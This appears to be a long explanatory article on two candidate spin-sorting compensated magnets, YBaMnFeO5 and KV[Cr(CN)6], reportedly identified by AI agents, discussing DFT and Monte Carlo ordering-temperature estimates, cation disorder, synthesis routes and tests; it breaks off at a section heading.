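E = J × the sum of S₁·S₂ over neighbouring pairs

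The product S₁·S₂ is +S² when two arrows point the same way and −S² when they point opposite ways. J is the exchange strength, and a positive J favours neighbouring arrows that point opposite ways.

J is calculated from the DFT energies of the magnetic arrangements. Turning all the moments from opposed to parallel raises the energy of each neighbouring pair by 2JS². If each atom has eight nearest neighbours, there are four pairs per atom, because two atoms share each pair. The total rise is then 8JS² per atom. Guo and colleagues obtained a JS² of 8.75 meV for Mn(CN)2 and 3.10 meV for Co(CN)2, which would correspond to rises of 70 and 25 meV per magnetic atom.

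Mean-field theory gives a quick estimate of the ordering temperature. It replaces the fluctuating neighbours of each atom with their average. Below a certain temperature, that average is strong enough to keep the atom aligned, and the atom in turn helps to maintain the average. For eight neighbours this temperature is

T = 8JS²/(3k)

For Mn(CN)2, 8 × 8.75 / 3 is 23.3 meV. Dividing by Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin, gives 271 K. The same calculation for Co(CN)2 gives 96 K.

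These estimates are too high because real neighbours fluctuate together, which helps heat to break up the order. A Monte Carlo simulation includes this effect. The computer stores a block of arrows, often a few thousand, and tries a small random change to one of them. It keeps any change that lowers the energy, and keeps a change that raises the energy by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/kT). After many thousands of rounds at each temperature, the block's heat capacity is found to peak at the temperature where the order disappears. Guo and colleagues took their values of 210 K and 75 K from these peaks.

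| | Mn(CN)2 | Co(CN)2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JS² | 8.75 meV | 3.10 meV |
| Mean-field estimate, eight neighbours | 271 K | 96 K |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 210 K | 75 K |
| Monte Carlo with quantum correction | 294 K | 125 K |

Guo and colleagues' paper doesn't state the number of neighbours. The figure of eight is inferred from the crystal structure, where each metal atom has eight others at the shortest distance. It also fits the results, because precise simulations of classical arrows in this arrangement put the ordering temperature at about 77% of the mean-field value, and 210 K is 78% of 271 K. But only four of the eight neighbours share a cyanide group with the atom. If nearly all the exchange runs through those four, the true ordering temperature is probably lower, because fewer neighbours make order more fragile.

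A further correction works in the opposite direction, raising the simulated temperature. Classical arrows have a squared length of S², while a quantum spin has a squared length of S(S+1). Multiplying the simulated temperature by (S+1)/S roughly makes up for this difference. Alaei, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum benchmarks for magnetic energies and transition temperatures*, tested the rule on 17 compounds by running classical and quantum simulations with the same exchange strengths. The correction reduced the average difference between the classical and quantum transition temperatures from 81.7 K to 8.2 K.

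The factor is 1.4 for Mn(CN)2 and 1.67 for Co(CN)2. Multiplying Guo and colleagues' ordering temperature of 210 K for Mn(CN)2 by 1.4 gives about 294 K, so the compound would order at about room temperature, which is still too low for a memory chip. Their 210 K may therefore be an underestimate.

### How far off the predicted temperatures are

Mosleh and Alaei used DFT energies and Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the ordering temperatures of 29 antiferromagnetic insulators, then compared them with experiment. The PBE temperatures were off by 113% on average and were nearly always too high. The PBE+U temperatures were off by 53% on average and were usually too low, and the quantum correction reduced this error to 44%. Nearly half the corrected values were within 20% of the measured ones, but three were off by more than 100%. PBE+U was better at ranking the compounds, with a correlation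 of 0.92 between calculated and measured temperatures.

The errors go in opposite directions because of how electrons carry exchange from one metal atom to the next. In a simple model of an insulating magnet, which Meinert uses to explain the trend,

J = 4t²/U

where t measures how easily an electron hops between the atoms and U is now the full repulsion between two electrons on one atom. PBE lets the electrons spread too easily, which makes J too large. Adding a U term makes hopping harder, and too large a term makes J too small. Other things being equal, doubling the full repulsion would halve both J and the ordering temperature.

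Meinert varied the U term for several compounds with the same crystal structure and found that no single value suited them all. The calculations agreed best with experiment at U = 0 for chromium dioxide, a metal, and at 1 eV for manganese dioxide, while manganese difluoride needed more than 4 eV. Calculating U can also give the wrong result. For the oxide Li2MnO3, Mosleh and Alaei's method gave a U of 6.39 eV, and the calculation with that value predicted a ferromagnet. The compound is an antiferromagnet, which the calculation reproduces only with U below 2.01 eV.

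Rezaei and colleagues tested two newer functionals, SCAN and r2SCAN, on 48 antiferromagnetic materials. The average error in ordering temperature was 23% for SCAN and 22% for r2SCAN, compared with 87% for PBE and 54% for PBE+U in earlier data. The two newer functionals can still give different results for a single compound. Manganese telluride orders at 310 K, just above room temperature, but SCAN predicted 232 K and r2SCAN predicted 356 K.

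Part of this success comes from errors that cancel. Rezaei and colleagues used classical simulations, which predict temperatures that are too low, and did not apply the quantum correction. For nickel oxide, r2SCAN gave 446 K, fairly close to the measured 523 K, but the correction would double the prediction to 892 K. Alaei and colleagues avoided this problem by testing magnetic energies instead of temperatures. They calculated the energy needed to turn all the moments parallel in five antiferromagnets and compared it with values derived from exchange strengths measured by neutron scattering. The values below are in meV per magnetic atom.

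| Compound | PBE | PBE+U | HSE06 | From neutron experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MnO | 152 | 45 | 87 | 64 |
| Cr2O3 | 141 | 33 | 67 | 81 |
| MnTe | 177 | 64 | 111 | 83 |
| NiO | 272 | 84 | 115 | 106 |
| Fe2O3 | 393 | 171 | 339 | 240 |
| Average error | 112 | 35 | 35 | |

HSE06 was no better on average than PBE+U, so its advantage for band gaps doesn't carry over to ordering temperatures. It was too high for four of the five compounds, while PBE+U was too low for all of them. Running both methods may therefore bracket the true value, though it wouldn't have done so for Cr2O3. Rezaei and colleagues had concluded that HSE06 makes ordering temperatures too low. They inferred this from its smaller energy differences compared with SCAN, whose own temperatures came from classical simulations. The neutron comparison is more direct, but five compounds are a small sample. (Alaei is an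 author of all three benchmarks, so they are not fully independent.)

### What "at room temperature" rests on

DFT, as used here, describes a crystal at absolute zero, so the band gap, spin window and zero net moment it predicts apply at that temperature. The claim that a material works at room temperature comes from comparing its ordering temperature with room temperature, and the width of its spin window with the thermal energy.

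Neither comparison shows what the bands look like in a warm crystal. Heat usually narrows band gaps a little. It also shrinks the average moments. In mean-field theory, the average moment of an atom with three unpaired electrons falls to about 65% of its absolute-zero value at 80% of the ordering temperature. The spin splitting depends on those moments, so the window may be narrower or less clean than calculated for absolute zero.

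The ordering temperature needs a wide margin too. If a method can be wrong by 44% of the true value in either direction, a prediction of 400 K means the true value could be anywhere from about 280 to 710 K. Both the ordering temperature and the spin window of YBaMnFeO5 must be calculated, but chemists have measured the ordering temperature of KV[Cr(CN)6], so only its spin window is a prediction.

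## What is YBaMnFeO5, and would it work if it could be made?

The agents designed YBaMnFeO5 so that its manganese atoms form one magnetic sublattice and its iron atoms the other. Vals AI reports a band gap of 2.35 eV in HSE06, about twice silicon's, and found no earlier proposal of the compound as a Luttinger-compensated magnet. Darth Sahara (2026), in *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных*, a Russian news account of the announcement, reports that its spin window is clearly wider than the thermal energy at room temperature (26 meV). According to the same account, the compound's main weakness is that manganese and iron have to alternate perfectly, and the standard ways of making such oxides would leave them mixed.

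### A checkerboard of two metals

YBaMnFeO5 has the formula of a known compound, YBaMn2O5, with half of the manganese replaced by iron. Chapman, Attfield and colleagues described YBaMn2O5 in *A Ferrimagnetic Manganese Oxide with a Layered Perovskite Structure* (1996). In an ordinary perovskite, each small metal atom sits at the centre of an octahedron of six oxygen atoms, and larger metal atoms fill the spaces between the octahedra. In YBaMn2O5, the larger atoms are yttrium and barium, which occupy alternate layers.

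The yttrium layers contain no oxygen, so each manganese atom has only five oxygen neighbours. They form a square-based pyramid, with four roughly in the manganese atom's own layer and the fifth in the barium layer. The Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal properties, lists eight oxygen neighbours for each yttrium atom, all 2.44 ångströms away, and twelve for each barium atom.

Manganese and iron atoms alternate in all three directions in YBaMnFeO5, forming a 3D checkerboard. Each manganese atom has six iron atoms as its nearest metal neighbours, five linked to it through an oxygen atom and the sixth across the yttrium layer. If every magnetic moment points opposite to its nearest neighbours, an arrangement called G-type order, all the manganese moments point one way and all the iron moments point the other. No symmetry operation can swap the two sublattices, because they consist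 of different elements.

In YBaMn2O5, manganese atoms that have lost two electrons (Mn2+) alternate in a checkerboard with ones that have lost three (Mn3+), and the pattern persists up to at least 600 °C. Only electrons have to move to form that pattern, while the checkerboard in YBaMnFeO5 would require whole atoms to move, which is much harder in a solid.

### Counting the electrons

Yttrium gives up three electrons and barium two, while the five oxygen atoms take up ten. Manganese and iron must supply the other five. Neutral manganese has seven outer electrons and neutral iron has eight, so ten d electrons remain between them. This is the number in the rule that Akai's group proposed for compensated magnets.

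The ten can be divided in two plausible ways:

| Charges | d electrons | Unpaired electrons | Net spin moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mn2+ and Fe3+ | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Mn3+ and Fe2+ | 4 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

The spin moments cancel under either division, but the total moment is more likely to cancel under the first. There, each atom has five d electrons, one in each d orbital, so it has almost no orbital moment whatever the shape of its surroundings. Under the second division, Fe2+ has a sixth d electron, which can give it an orbital moment that might not cancel.

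Basic chemistry favours Mn2+ with Fe3+, because removing a third electron from an isolated atom takes about 30.7 eV for iron and 33.7 eV for manganese. Chemists have made a similar compound, LaBaFeMnO5, with lanthanum in place of yttrium. Mössbauer spectroscopy, which uses gamma rays to probe the surroundings of iron nuclei, showed that its iron is Fe3+.

The same picture gives a rough idea of the sorting. Suppose the manganese moments point up and the iron moments down. The easiest electron to remove is probably one of manganese's five, which all have spin up. An added electron would probably go to iron, where the five spin-down places are full, so it would also need to have spin up. Unlike in Guo and colleagues' cyanides, both edges of the gap would then have the same spin, so doping with either electrons or holes would give a current of that spin. Oxygen states also mix into the lower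 edge, so this argument can't predict the width of the window.

Having five unpaired electrons on each atom should also help when the crystal is warm. The strongest exchange forces are probably between manganese and iron, because they are nearest neighbours, and under these forces both sublattices lose magnetization equally as the temperature rises. Only the forces within each sublattice would upset this balance, and they should matter less here than in Şaşıoğlu's compounds.

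### What the known relatives suggest

Measurements on related compounds give some independent support for the prediction that YBaMnFeO5 stays magnetically ordered at room temperature. The temperatures below are approximate.

| Compound | Unpaired electrons on the two metals | Magnetic order | Ordering temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YBaMn2O5 | 5 and 4 | Ferrimagnetic | 165 K |
| YBaFe2O5 | 5 and 4 | Antiferromagnetic | 430 K |
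| YBaCuFeO5 | 1 and 5 | Antiferromagnetic, often spiral when cooler | 440 K |
| LaBaFeMnO5 | 5 and 5 | Iron moments antiferromagnetic | Above 300 K |

YBaMn2O5 has one d electron too few per pair of manganese atoms for its magnetic moments to cancel. The moments of its two sublattices differ by 5 − 4 = 1 Bohr magneton per pair, which makes it a ferrimagnet. *Spin charge and orbital ordering* (2002) reproduced this ferrimagnetic order in calculations and found the compound to be a semiconductor only when the calculations included it. If the gap in YBaMnFeO5 depends on magnetic order in the same way, it might narrow considerably as the crystal approaches its ordering temperature.

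YBaFe2O5 has one electron too many, but its moments still cancel. According to *Density Functional Theory Studies* (2007), a different d orbital determines the ordering in the iron compound than in the manganese one. Its Fe2+ and Fe3+ atoms form rows instead of a checkerboard, so half the atoms of each kind have their moments up and half have them down, which makes the compound an ordinary antiferromagnet.

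YBaMnFeO5 would probably order at a higher temperature than the average for the manganese and iron compounds, which is about 300 K and too low for a memory chip. The manganese compound contains Mn3+, which lacks an electron in the orbital that points towards the four oxygen atoms in its layer. This weakens its exchange with its neighbours in the layer. If the metals in YBaMnFeO5 are Mn2+ and Fe3+, both would have an electron in that orbital.

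LaBaFeMnO5 is the best guide to how YBaMnFeO5 would behave, because it also contains manganese and iron and is magnetically ordered at 300 K. The measurement of that order doesn't show whether the manganese and iron alternate. If they do, LaBaFeMnO5, which chemists already know how to make, could itself be a Luttinger-compensated magnet.

### What happens when manganese and iron trade places

Exchange through oxygen usually makes the magnetic moments of two atoms with five unpaired electrons point in opposite directions, whether the atoms are manganese or iron. An iron atom on a manganese site therefore takes the direction of its new sublattice. It has the same number of unpaired electrons as the manganese atom it replaced, so the total moment stays at zero. Even a completely random mixture of iron and manganese could have almost no net moment.

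The sorting would degrade much more. A manganese atom on an iron site has its electron spins pointing down, so it adds spin-down states near the upper edge of the filled band, where only spin-up states should be. If 5% of the manganese atoms are on the wrong sites, roughly 5% of the states near that edge have the wrong spin. A wide window doesn't help, because these states are inside it. If the manganese and iron are mixed randomly, the two sublattices are the same on average and the sorting disappears.

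The 5% figure may be too optimistic. A misplaced manganese atom is surrounded by other Mn2+ ions instead of the more strongly charged Fe3+, so its electrons are bound less tightly. Their energies probably lie above the normal band edge, and holes would tend to collect on that atom. By the same reasoning, misplaced iron atoms would attract added electrons. In both cases the trapped charges would have the wrong spin.

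Errors in composition, by contrast, do leave a net moment. If a sample contained 5% too much manganese and 5% too little iron, with the extra manganese on iron sites as Mn3+, the net moment would be 0.05 Bohr magnetons per formula unit. If it contained 5.05 oxygen atoms per formula unit instead of 5, the extra oxygen would take 0.1 electrons, probably from manganese, and leave a net moment of 0.1 Bohr magnetons.

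### How much disorder to expect

Darth Sahara reports that the checkerboard breaks down at about 950 K (677 °C), while synthesis of such oxides takes 900–1,300 °C. The atoms would therefore be randomly arranged when the compound forms. They could settle into the checkerboard during cooling, but only while they can still move.

Mean-field theory gives an estimate of the disorder that remains. Let p be the degree of order, from 0 for a random arrangement to 1 for a perfect checkerboard. At an absolute temperature T,

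p = tanh(950p/T)

and the share of misplaced atoms is (1 − p)/2. The theory exaggerates the disorder, so the last column gives approximate values from precise simulations of the same kind of ordering on a simple cubic grid.

| Temperature at which the atoms stop moving | Misplaced atoms, mean-field theory | Misplaced atoms, simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 677 °C or above | 50% | 50% |
| 487 °C | 14% | 7% |
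| 392 °C | 9% | 4% |
| 202 °C | 2% | Under 1% |

With 7% of the atoms misplaced, the spin polarisation would be at most about 86%, even without the effect of heat. For it to reach 98%, the atoms would have to keep rearranging themselves until the material cooled to somewhere between 200 and 300 °C. Metal atoms in an oxide barely move at those temperatures, so a practical sample would probably keep more disorder than 98% polarisation allows.

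The electrical attraction between unlike charges and the difference in ion size both favour a checkerboard. With five oxygen neighbours, Mn2+ has a radius of about 0.75 ångströms and Fe3+ about 0.58. But the calculation behind the 950 K figure already includes both effects, so they are no reason to expect a better result.

### Lessons from compounds with mixed metals

In YBaCuFeO5, copper and iron also differ in charge by one (Cu2+ and Fe3+), yet they often fail to order completely. Zhang (2022), in *Magnetic properties of a highly ordered single crystal of the layered perovskite*, notes that yttrium and barium are fully ordered, while the arrangement of copper and iron depends strongly on how the sample is made.

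This disorder changes the magnetism. In some samples, misplaced atoms create exchange forces that compete with the others, so the magnetic moments turn from layer to layer in a spiral. *Magnetic properties of highly ordered single crystals with layered YBaCuFeO5 structure* (2023) explains that the spiral survives to higher temperatures when more atoms are misplaced. Researchers have raised that temperature limit by about 150 degrees, to above room temperature, by cooling samples at different rates. In *Weak ferromagnetism linked to the high-temperature spiral phase of YBaCuFeO5*, Lyu, Morin and colleagues also connect the spiral phase with a small net magnetisation.

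YBaMnFeO5 may not form the magnetic spiral seen in YBaCuFeO5. In YBaCuFeO5, some pairs of neighbouring metal atoms favour parallel moments and others favour opposite ones, so these preferences can conflict when copper and iron atoms swap places. In YBaMnFeO5, every manganese and iron atom has five unpaired electrons, so all the pairs linked through oxygen should favour opposite moments. The two compounds are more alike in how they form, and manganese and iron may also end up disordered, because a difference in charge was not enough to keep copper and iron in order in YBaCuFeO5.

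NdBaMnCoO5 is a more direct warning. It has manganese and cobalt where YBaMnFeO5 has manganese and iron, and their charges also add up to +5. *Facile syntheses, crystal structures and magnetic properties of NdBaMnCoO5 and NdBaMnCoO6* (2008) reports that neutron diffraction showed complete order between neodymium and barium, but none between manganese and cobalt. Its moments still ordered antiferromagnetically at low temperature. A sample of YBaMnFeO5 could likewise have magnetic order and no net moment, but no useful ordering of manganese and iron.

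Sr2FeMnO5 has the same formula as YBaMnFeO5, except that strontium replaces both yttrium and barium. According to *Local and average structures and magnetic properties*, it is cubic, with no long-range order in its missing oxygen atoms. It also takes up oxygen from the air at room temperature. Yttrium and barium should keep the missing oxygen in fixed layers, but the manganese in YBaMnFeO5 may be as easy to oxidise as that in Sr2FeMnO5.

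### Ways to make an ordered sample

The simplest approach would be to make the compound at high temperature and then hold it for weeks at perhaps 500–600 °C. At that temperature a partial checkerboard would be the most stable arrangement, and the atoms might still be able to move into it. The sample would then have to cool very slowly.

Air has to be kept out during this treatment. Fabrelli (2026) reports that synthesis in air gives unwanted compounds, and that the related manganese oxides take up and release oxygen at 200–500 °C. The slow cooling would have to pass through that range. Chemists have made YBaMn2O5 in sealed containers with a second material that absorbs stray oxygen, and the same method would be a natural starting point for YBaMnFeO5.

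A thin film could avoid much of the problem, because the grower chooses which atoms arrive in each layer. The film would have to grow along the cube's long diagonal, because layers perpendicular to it alternate between all manganese and all iron, whereas layers parallel to a cube face each contain both metals in a checkerboard. Researchers have grown iron-chromium perovskites along the diagonal to get this alternation. Growth still requires heat, but each layer needs to stay hot only briefly. A further difficulty is that yttrium and barium would have to separate into their own layers at an angle to the growth direction. This still looks like the more promising route, and a memory device would need only a thin film.

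A related oxide offers some encouragement. *Computational prediction and experimental confirmation of B-site doping in YBa2Fe3O8* describes using DFT to predict how manganese would enter an yttrium-barium-iron oxide, then making a pure sample with one manganese atom for every two iron atoms. X-rays, neutrons and Mössbauer spectroscopy were used to check the sample. Its ratio of yttrium to barium was 1.175 to 1.825, rather than the 1 to 2 of the original compound. The experiment shows that chemists can put manganese into this kind of structure guided by a calculation, but an equal mixture of manganese and iron in perfect alternation is a stricter target.

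### How to test a sample

Diffraction should come first, because the other tests are meaningful only if the atoms are ordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and Mn2+ and Fe3+ both have 23, so ordinary X-ray diffraction can hardly distinguish them. Neutrons scatter from nuclei, with a strength of 9.5 femtometres for iron and −3.7 for manganese. The minus sign means the scattered wave is inverted. A checkerboard would therefore produce strong extra peaks, with intensity proportional to p². If 7% of the atoms were misplaced, the peaks would have about 74% of their full intensity.

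G-type magnetic order produces peaks in the same places, because neutrons also scatter from magnetic moments. Measuring the sample above its magnetic ordering temperature removes the magnetic part and leaves the part due to the atoms. Measurements during cooling would show the temperature at which the magnetic order appears, which way the moments point and how large they are on each sublattice. Mössbauer spectroscopy could separately check whether the iron is Fe3+ and whether its atoms all have similar surroundings.

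A magnetometer would measure the net moment, which should be close to zero at low temperature. A clear moment would suggest the wrong composition, extra oxygen or a magnetic impurity. A moment near zero would be much weaker evidence that the sample is correct, since a random mixture could have one too.

The band gap is easy to check by measuring which light the compound absorbs. A gap of 2.35 eV corresponds to a wavelength of about 528 nanometres, so the compound should absorb blue light strongly and let most red light through. This measurement wouldn't reveal the spins at the edges of the gap.

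Researchers could use spin-resolved photoemission, in which ultraviolet light knocks electrons out of a crystal and a detector measures their energy and spin. This would test the window for holes, because the method detects electrons from the filled band. The sample would need a region where all the manganese moments point the same way, since regions with opposite order would cancel each other's signals.

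The sorting could also be tested electrically. Mencos, Baďura and colleagues (2026), in *Time-reversal-symmetry-breaking spin injection from a compensated magnet*, sent electrons from Mn5Si3, a magnet with no net magnetisation, into a non-magnetic channel and detected their spin at a ferromagnetic electrode further along. Reversing the magnetic state of Mn5Si3 reversed the signal. YBaMnFeO5 would have to be doped first, and its charges may move slowly. *Frustration-driven non-collinear magnetism and AC conduction mechanism in YBaCuFeO5 double perovskite* (2026) reports that charges in YBaCuFeO5 hop from place to place with the help of heat. If a doped film with a confirmed checkerboard gave a strong signal that reversed with its magnetic state, that would be good evidence that the sorting works.

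## What is KV[Cr(CN)6], and what was already known about it?

KV[Cr(CN)6] has a clear advantage over YBaMnFeO5 because it has already been made. Stephen Holmes and Gregory Girolami of the University of Illinois synthesized it in 1999 and found that it stays magnetically ordered up to 376 K (103 °C). It is a Prussian blue analogue, a crystal in which cyanide groups link metal atoms into a cubic network, as in the pigment Prussian blue. The agents calculated its band structure and identified it as a Luttinger-compensated magnet.

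### From a pigment to a magnet above 100 °C

Prussian blue, which dates from 1704, is a poor magnet. It orders magnetically only below 5.6 K, because half of its iron atoms have no unpaired electrons and the others interact through a chain of atoms more than 10 ångströms long. *Molecular Magnets Constructed from Cyanometalate Building Blocks* (Entley, Treadway and Girolami, 1995) reviews the attempts to improve on it. The ordering temperature reached about 50 K in 1956, in analogues in which every metal atom is magnetic, and 240 K in 1993, in a chromium compound.

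In 1995 Michel Verdaguer's group in Paris combined vanadium with chromium to make a compound that stays magnetically ordered above room temperature. *Three-Dimensional Network-Structured Cyanide-Based Magnets* (Miller, 2000) gives its ordering temperature as 315 K (42 °C). The crystal was far from ideal, with only 86 chromium atoms for every 100 vanadium atoms, and 58 of those vanadium atoms had lost three electrons (V3+) instead of two (V2+).

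Holmes (1999), in *Molecule-Based Magnets Constructed from Cyanometalate Building Blocks*, describes a route to better crystals. He and Girolami mixed a vanadium(II) salt with a salt containing [Cr(CN)6]3− units, and the mixture formed a gel before it crystallized. The composition depends on which other positive ions are present. Without any, the charges of V2+ and [Cr(CN)6]3− balance only at two chromium atoms for every three vanadium atoms, which leaves a third of the chromium sites empty. Adding one potassium ion per vanadium atom balances the charge with every chromium site filled.

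The product was KV[Cr(CN)6] with two water molecules per formula unit and a little leftover salt. Holmes called its ordering temperature the highest yet seen in a molecule-based magnet, and a note by the Girolami Group suggested that the material could lead to practical applications. Miller's group reported a less regular vanadium-chromium cyanide at about the same time, with an ordering temperature of 372 K. *A breakthrough cyanide-bridged molecular magnet* reports that researchers at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków have since surpassed both with a related vanadium-molybdenum cyanide that stays ordered above 400 K.

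### Why vanadium and chromium couple so strongly

Vanadium and chromium atoms alternate at the corners of cubes about 5.2 ångströms wide, with a cyanide group along each edge. Six carbon atoms surround each chromium atom, and six nitrogen atoms surround each vanadium atom. There are enough potassium ions to fill half of the cubes, and water molecules occupy some of the remaining space.

Neutral vanadium has five outer electrons and neutral chromium has six, so V2+ and Cr3+ both have three d electrons. On each ion, these electrons occupy the three lower-energy d orbitals, one in each, and all have the same spin. If vanadium's spins point up and chromium's point down, they cancel (3 − 3 = 0).

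The orbitals in this group overlap with empty orbitals on the cyanide, which lets their electrons spread part of the way towards the next metal atom. Two electrons can share an orbital only if their spins are opposite, so an electron from vanadium can spread onto chromium more easily when chromium's electrons have the opposite spin. Because spreading lowers the electron's energy, neighbouring moments line up in opposite directions.

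Electrons in the other two orbitals weaken this coupling because they favour parallel moments. V2+ and Cr3+ have no electrons in these orbitals, while Mn2+ has two. CsMn[Cr(CN)6], which pairs Mn2+ with Cr3+ in the same kind of network, orders at only 90 K.

Vanadium also helps because its d electrons are loosely held and extend further onto the cyanide. Entley and colleagues compared three compounds that pair Mn2+ with different ions that each have three d electrons. The ordering temperature was 49 K with Mn4+, 90 K with Cr3+ and 125 K with V2+. Vanadium is bonded to carbon in the V2+ compound and to nitrogen in KV[Cr(CN)6], but the pattern seems to hold in both. *Nonaqueous Synthesis of Low-Vacancy Chromium Hexacyanochromate* (Schart, Torres-Cavanillas and colleagues, 2024) reports a version with Cr3+ on both kinds of site that ordered at about 240 K, well below the 376 K of KV[Cr(CN)6].

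### How the chromium content sets the moment

Let m be the number of chromium atoms per vanadium atom, and f the share of vanadium atoms that are V3+, which has two unpaired electrons instead of three. The net moment per vanadium atom, in Bohr magnetons, is then

M = (3 − f) − 3m

A negative value means that chromium has the larger total. The table applies this count to the published formulas.

| Compound | Chromium per vanadium | Share of V3+ | Net moment from the count | Measured ordering temperature |
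| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holmes and Girolami, no alkali metal | 0.66 | None | 1.0 | 330 K |
| Holmes and Girolami, with caesium | 0.94 | None | 0.2 | 338 K |
| Holmes and Girolami, with potassium | 1 | None | 0 | 376 K |
| Verdaguer's group, 1995 | 0.86 | 58% | −0.2 | 315 K |
| Miller's group, 1999 | 0.79 | 43% | 0.2 | 372 K |

A later measurement supports the count. At 5 K, a sample with two chromium atoms for every three vanadium atoms had a magnetisation of 0.98 Bohr magnetons per vanadium atom, close to the count's value of 1. But another sample with almost the same composition reached only 0.3 and ordered at 260 K instead of 310 K, so a low magnetisation can also be a sign of a poor sample.

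Chromium content also affects the ordering temperature, because a vanadium atom next to an empty site has fewer magnetic neighbours. When all the vanadium is V2+, mean-field theory makes the ordering temperature proportional to the square root of m. Scaling down from 376 K gives 365 K for the caesium compound and 305 K for the one without an alkali metal. The measured values are 338 K and 330 K. They fall in the predicted order, but composition is clearly not the only influence. Miller's compound orders at nearly the same temperature as KV[Cr(CN)6] despite its many empty sites and oxidised vanadium atoms.

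### Why a compound with zero moment behaved as a magnet

Girolami's group had predicted the cancellation four years before making the compound. Entley and colleagues wrote that two metals with three unpaired electrons each would most favour antiferromagnetic coupling, but that in a one-to-one compound their moments would "unfortunately" cancel completely. They wanted materials with an overall magnetisation, so they suggested leaving some sites of one metal empty.

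Yet Holmes classed KV[Cr(CN)6] as a ferrimagnet and plotted its magnetisation between 300 and 400 K, so the sample must have had some net moment. This doesn't contradict the electron count, because even a very small uncancelled moment can be measured. Miller's review includes a photograph of a magnet attracting his group's 372 K powder at room temperature, although the electron count gives that powder a net moment of only 0.2 Bohr magnetons. Laboratory magnetometers can detect moments thousands of times smaller.

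The number to compare with the electron count is the saturation magnetisation, which is the magnetisation that a strong field produces at a few kelvin. It would be zero if the 1999 crystals were perfectly compensated. It can't be worked out from the temperature at which the magnetisation disappears.

Missing [Cr(CN)6] units are a likely source of a leftover magnetic moment. If 1% of them are missing, the vanadium moments exceed the chromium moments by 0.03 Bohr magnetons per formula unit. Oxidation has the opposite effect, lowering the vanadium total by 0.01 if 1% of the vanadium atoms are V3+. A crystal with 1% of its chromium units missing and 3% of its vanadium oxidised would therefore have no net moment.

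Water and the leftover salt, potassium triflate, have no unpaired electrons, so they add no magnetic moment of their own. They make up about 10% and 5% of the mass of the 1999 crystals, respectively, so ignoring them when converting magnetisation per gram to magnetisation per formula unit would give a value about 15% too low. Water can also affect the magnetism indirectly. Boström, Kholina and Simonov (2025), in *Stimuli-responsive Prussian blue analogues*, note that temperature, pressure and absorbed molecules readily change the properties of these compounds, and that humidity can induce magnetism in some of them.

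Heat probably adds little net magnetisation in a well-made crystal. Vanadium and chromium atoms have the same number of magnetic neighbours and unpaired electrons, so, as in YBaMnFeO5, only forces within a sublattice could make the two sublattices' magnetisations unequal. These forces should be weak, since two vanadium atoms are never closer than 7.4 ångströms.

Schart and colleagues' chromium compound is the best indication of how few empty sites can remain. Empty sites are hard to avoid in water, because water molecules move into them and shield the surrounding metal atoms from one another. Schart's team instead used N-methylformamide, a solvent whose molecules are too large to do this. They first made a compound containing rubidium, then removed the rubidium with dilute nitric acid at 95 °C. The product had 0.996 [Cr(CN)6] units per chromium atom outside those units, as measured by X-ray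 analysis, which is full occupancy within the margin of error.

Neutron diffraction showed opposed moments of 2.78 ± 0.22 Bohr magnetons on the chromium atoms. The saturation magnetisation at 5 K was 0.038 Bohr magnetons per formula unit. According to Schart and colleagues, this small net moment would be explained by 1.3% missing units, 3.8% Cr2+, or uncancelled moments on the surfaces of the particles, which were 10 to 30 nanometres across. A similar net moment in KV[Cr(CN)6] would be easy to detect, although it would be only about 1% of the moment of a single metal atom.

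Near-perfect cancellation also occurs outside the cyanides. *Persistent compensated ferrimagnetism in the molecular framework* describes a compound with three pyrazines, which are small ring-shaped molecules, for each Cr3+ ion. Each pyrazine carries one unpaired electron, so the count is again 3 − 3 = 0, and the real material's net moment is exceptionally small.

### What was known, and what the agents added

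Experiments had already measured the ordering temperature of KV[Cr(CN)6] as 376 K. This measurement matters because ordering temperature is the property that calculations predict least reliably. For their chromium compound, Schart and colleagues calculated the exchange strength with HSE06 and used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn it into an ordering temperature. They got 323 K, about a third more than the measured 240 K. The quantum correction would raise the prediction to about 540 K.

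The agents added the band gap, the spin window and the connection to Luttinger compensation, but no one has yet tested these in the laboratory. Vals AI cautions that the cancellation is exact only in a perfect crystal near absolute zero. This caution applies to the 1999 crystals, which contained water and leftover salt.

Some evidence already existed that these cyanides have different bands for the two spins. Schart and colleagues' HSE06 calculation gave moments of 2.77 and −2.79 Bohr magnetons for the two kinds of chromium atom. The spin-up and spin-down states were distributed differently in energy, even though the net moment was zero, because one kind of chromium atom has carbon neighbours and the other has nitrogen neighbours. They took the result as confirmation of antiferromagnetic order and did not pursue it as a way of sorting electrons by spin.

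In KV[Cr(CN)6], vanadium and chromium are different metals with different surroundings, so any calculation that treats the two spins separately and starts from opposed magnetic moments should produce split bands. The agents' contribution was to notice that this old compound fitted the goal Guo and colleagues had set, and to calculate whether the split was wide enough at the edges of the gap.

A rough argument suggests that if vanadium's spin again points up, both edges of the gap have spin up, as in YBaMnFeO5. Since V2+ readily turns into V3+, the easiest electron to remove is probably one of vanadium's d electrons, which all have spin up. An added electron might go to chromium. The carbon neighbours split chromium's d orbitals so strongly that a fourth electron would pair up in the lower-energy group, where only spin-up places are free. The added electron could also go to vanadium's higher-energy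 d orbitals, where it would take spin up to match vanadium's other d electrons.

### Which defects would spoil the sorting

Common defects in KV[Cr(CN)6], such as a missing chromium unit or an oxidised vanadium atom, leave a net moment, but the remaining electrons on the nearby vanadium atoms still have spin up. These defects can shift energy levels into the gap without necessarily adding states of the wrong spin. In YBaMnFeO5, by contrast, manganese and iron atoms that trade places leave the net moment at zero but ruin the sorting of electrons by spin.

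The two metals are also unlikely to swap positions, because chromium enters the reaction already bonded to six carbon atoms and the crystal forms at about room temperature.

A more plausible problem is that a cyanide group flips, bonding chromium to nitrogen and vanadium to carbon. This happens in a related compound of iron and chromium. Entley and colleagues report that as its cyanide groups flip, the fresh brick-red solid turns brown within days and green after months at room temperature, or sooner at 100 °C. If enough cyanide groups around a chromium atom flipped, an added electron could enter that atom's upper group of orbitals with the wrong spin, spin down. Flipped groups can also lower the ordering temperature. Of two manganese cyanides, the one with flipped groups ordered at 31 K, while the other ordered at 37 K despite having empty sites.

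### How well it survives in air

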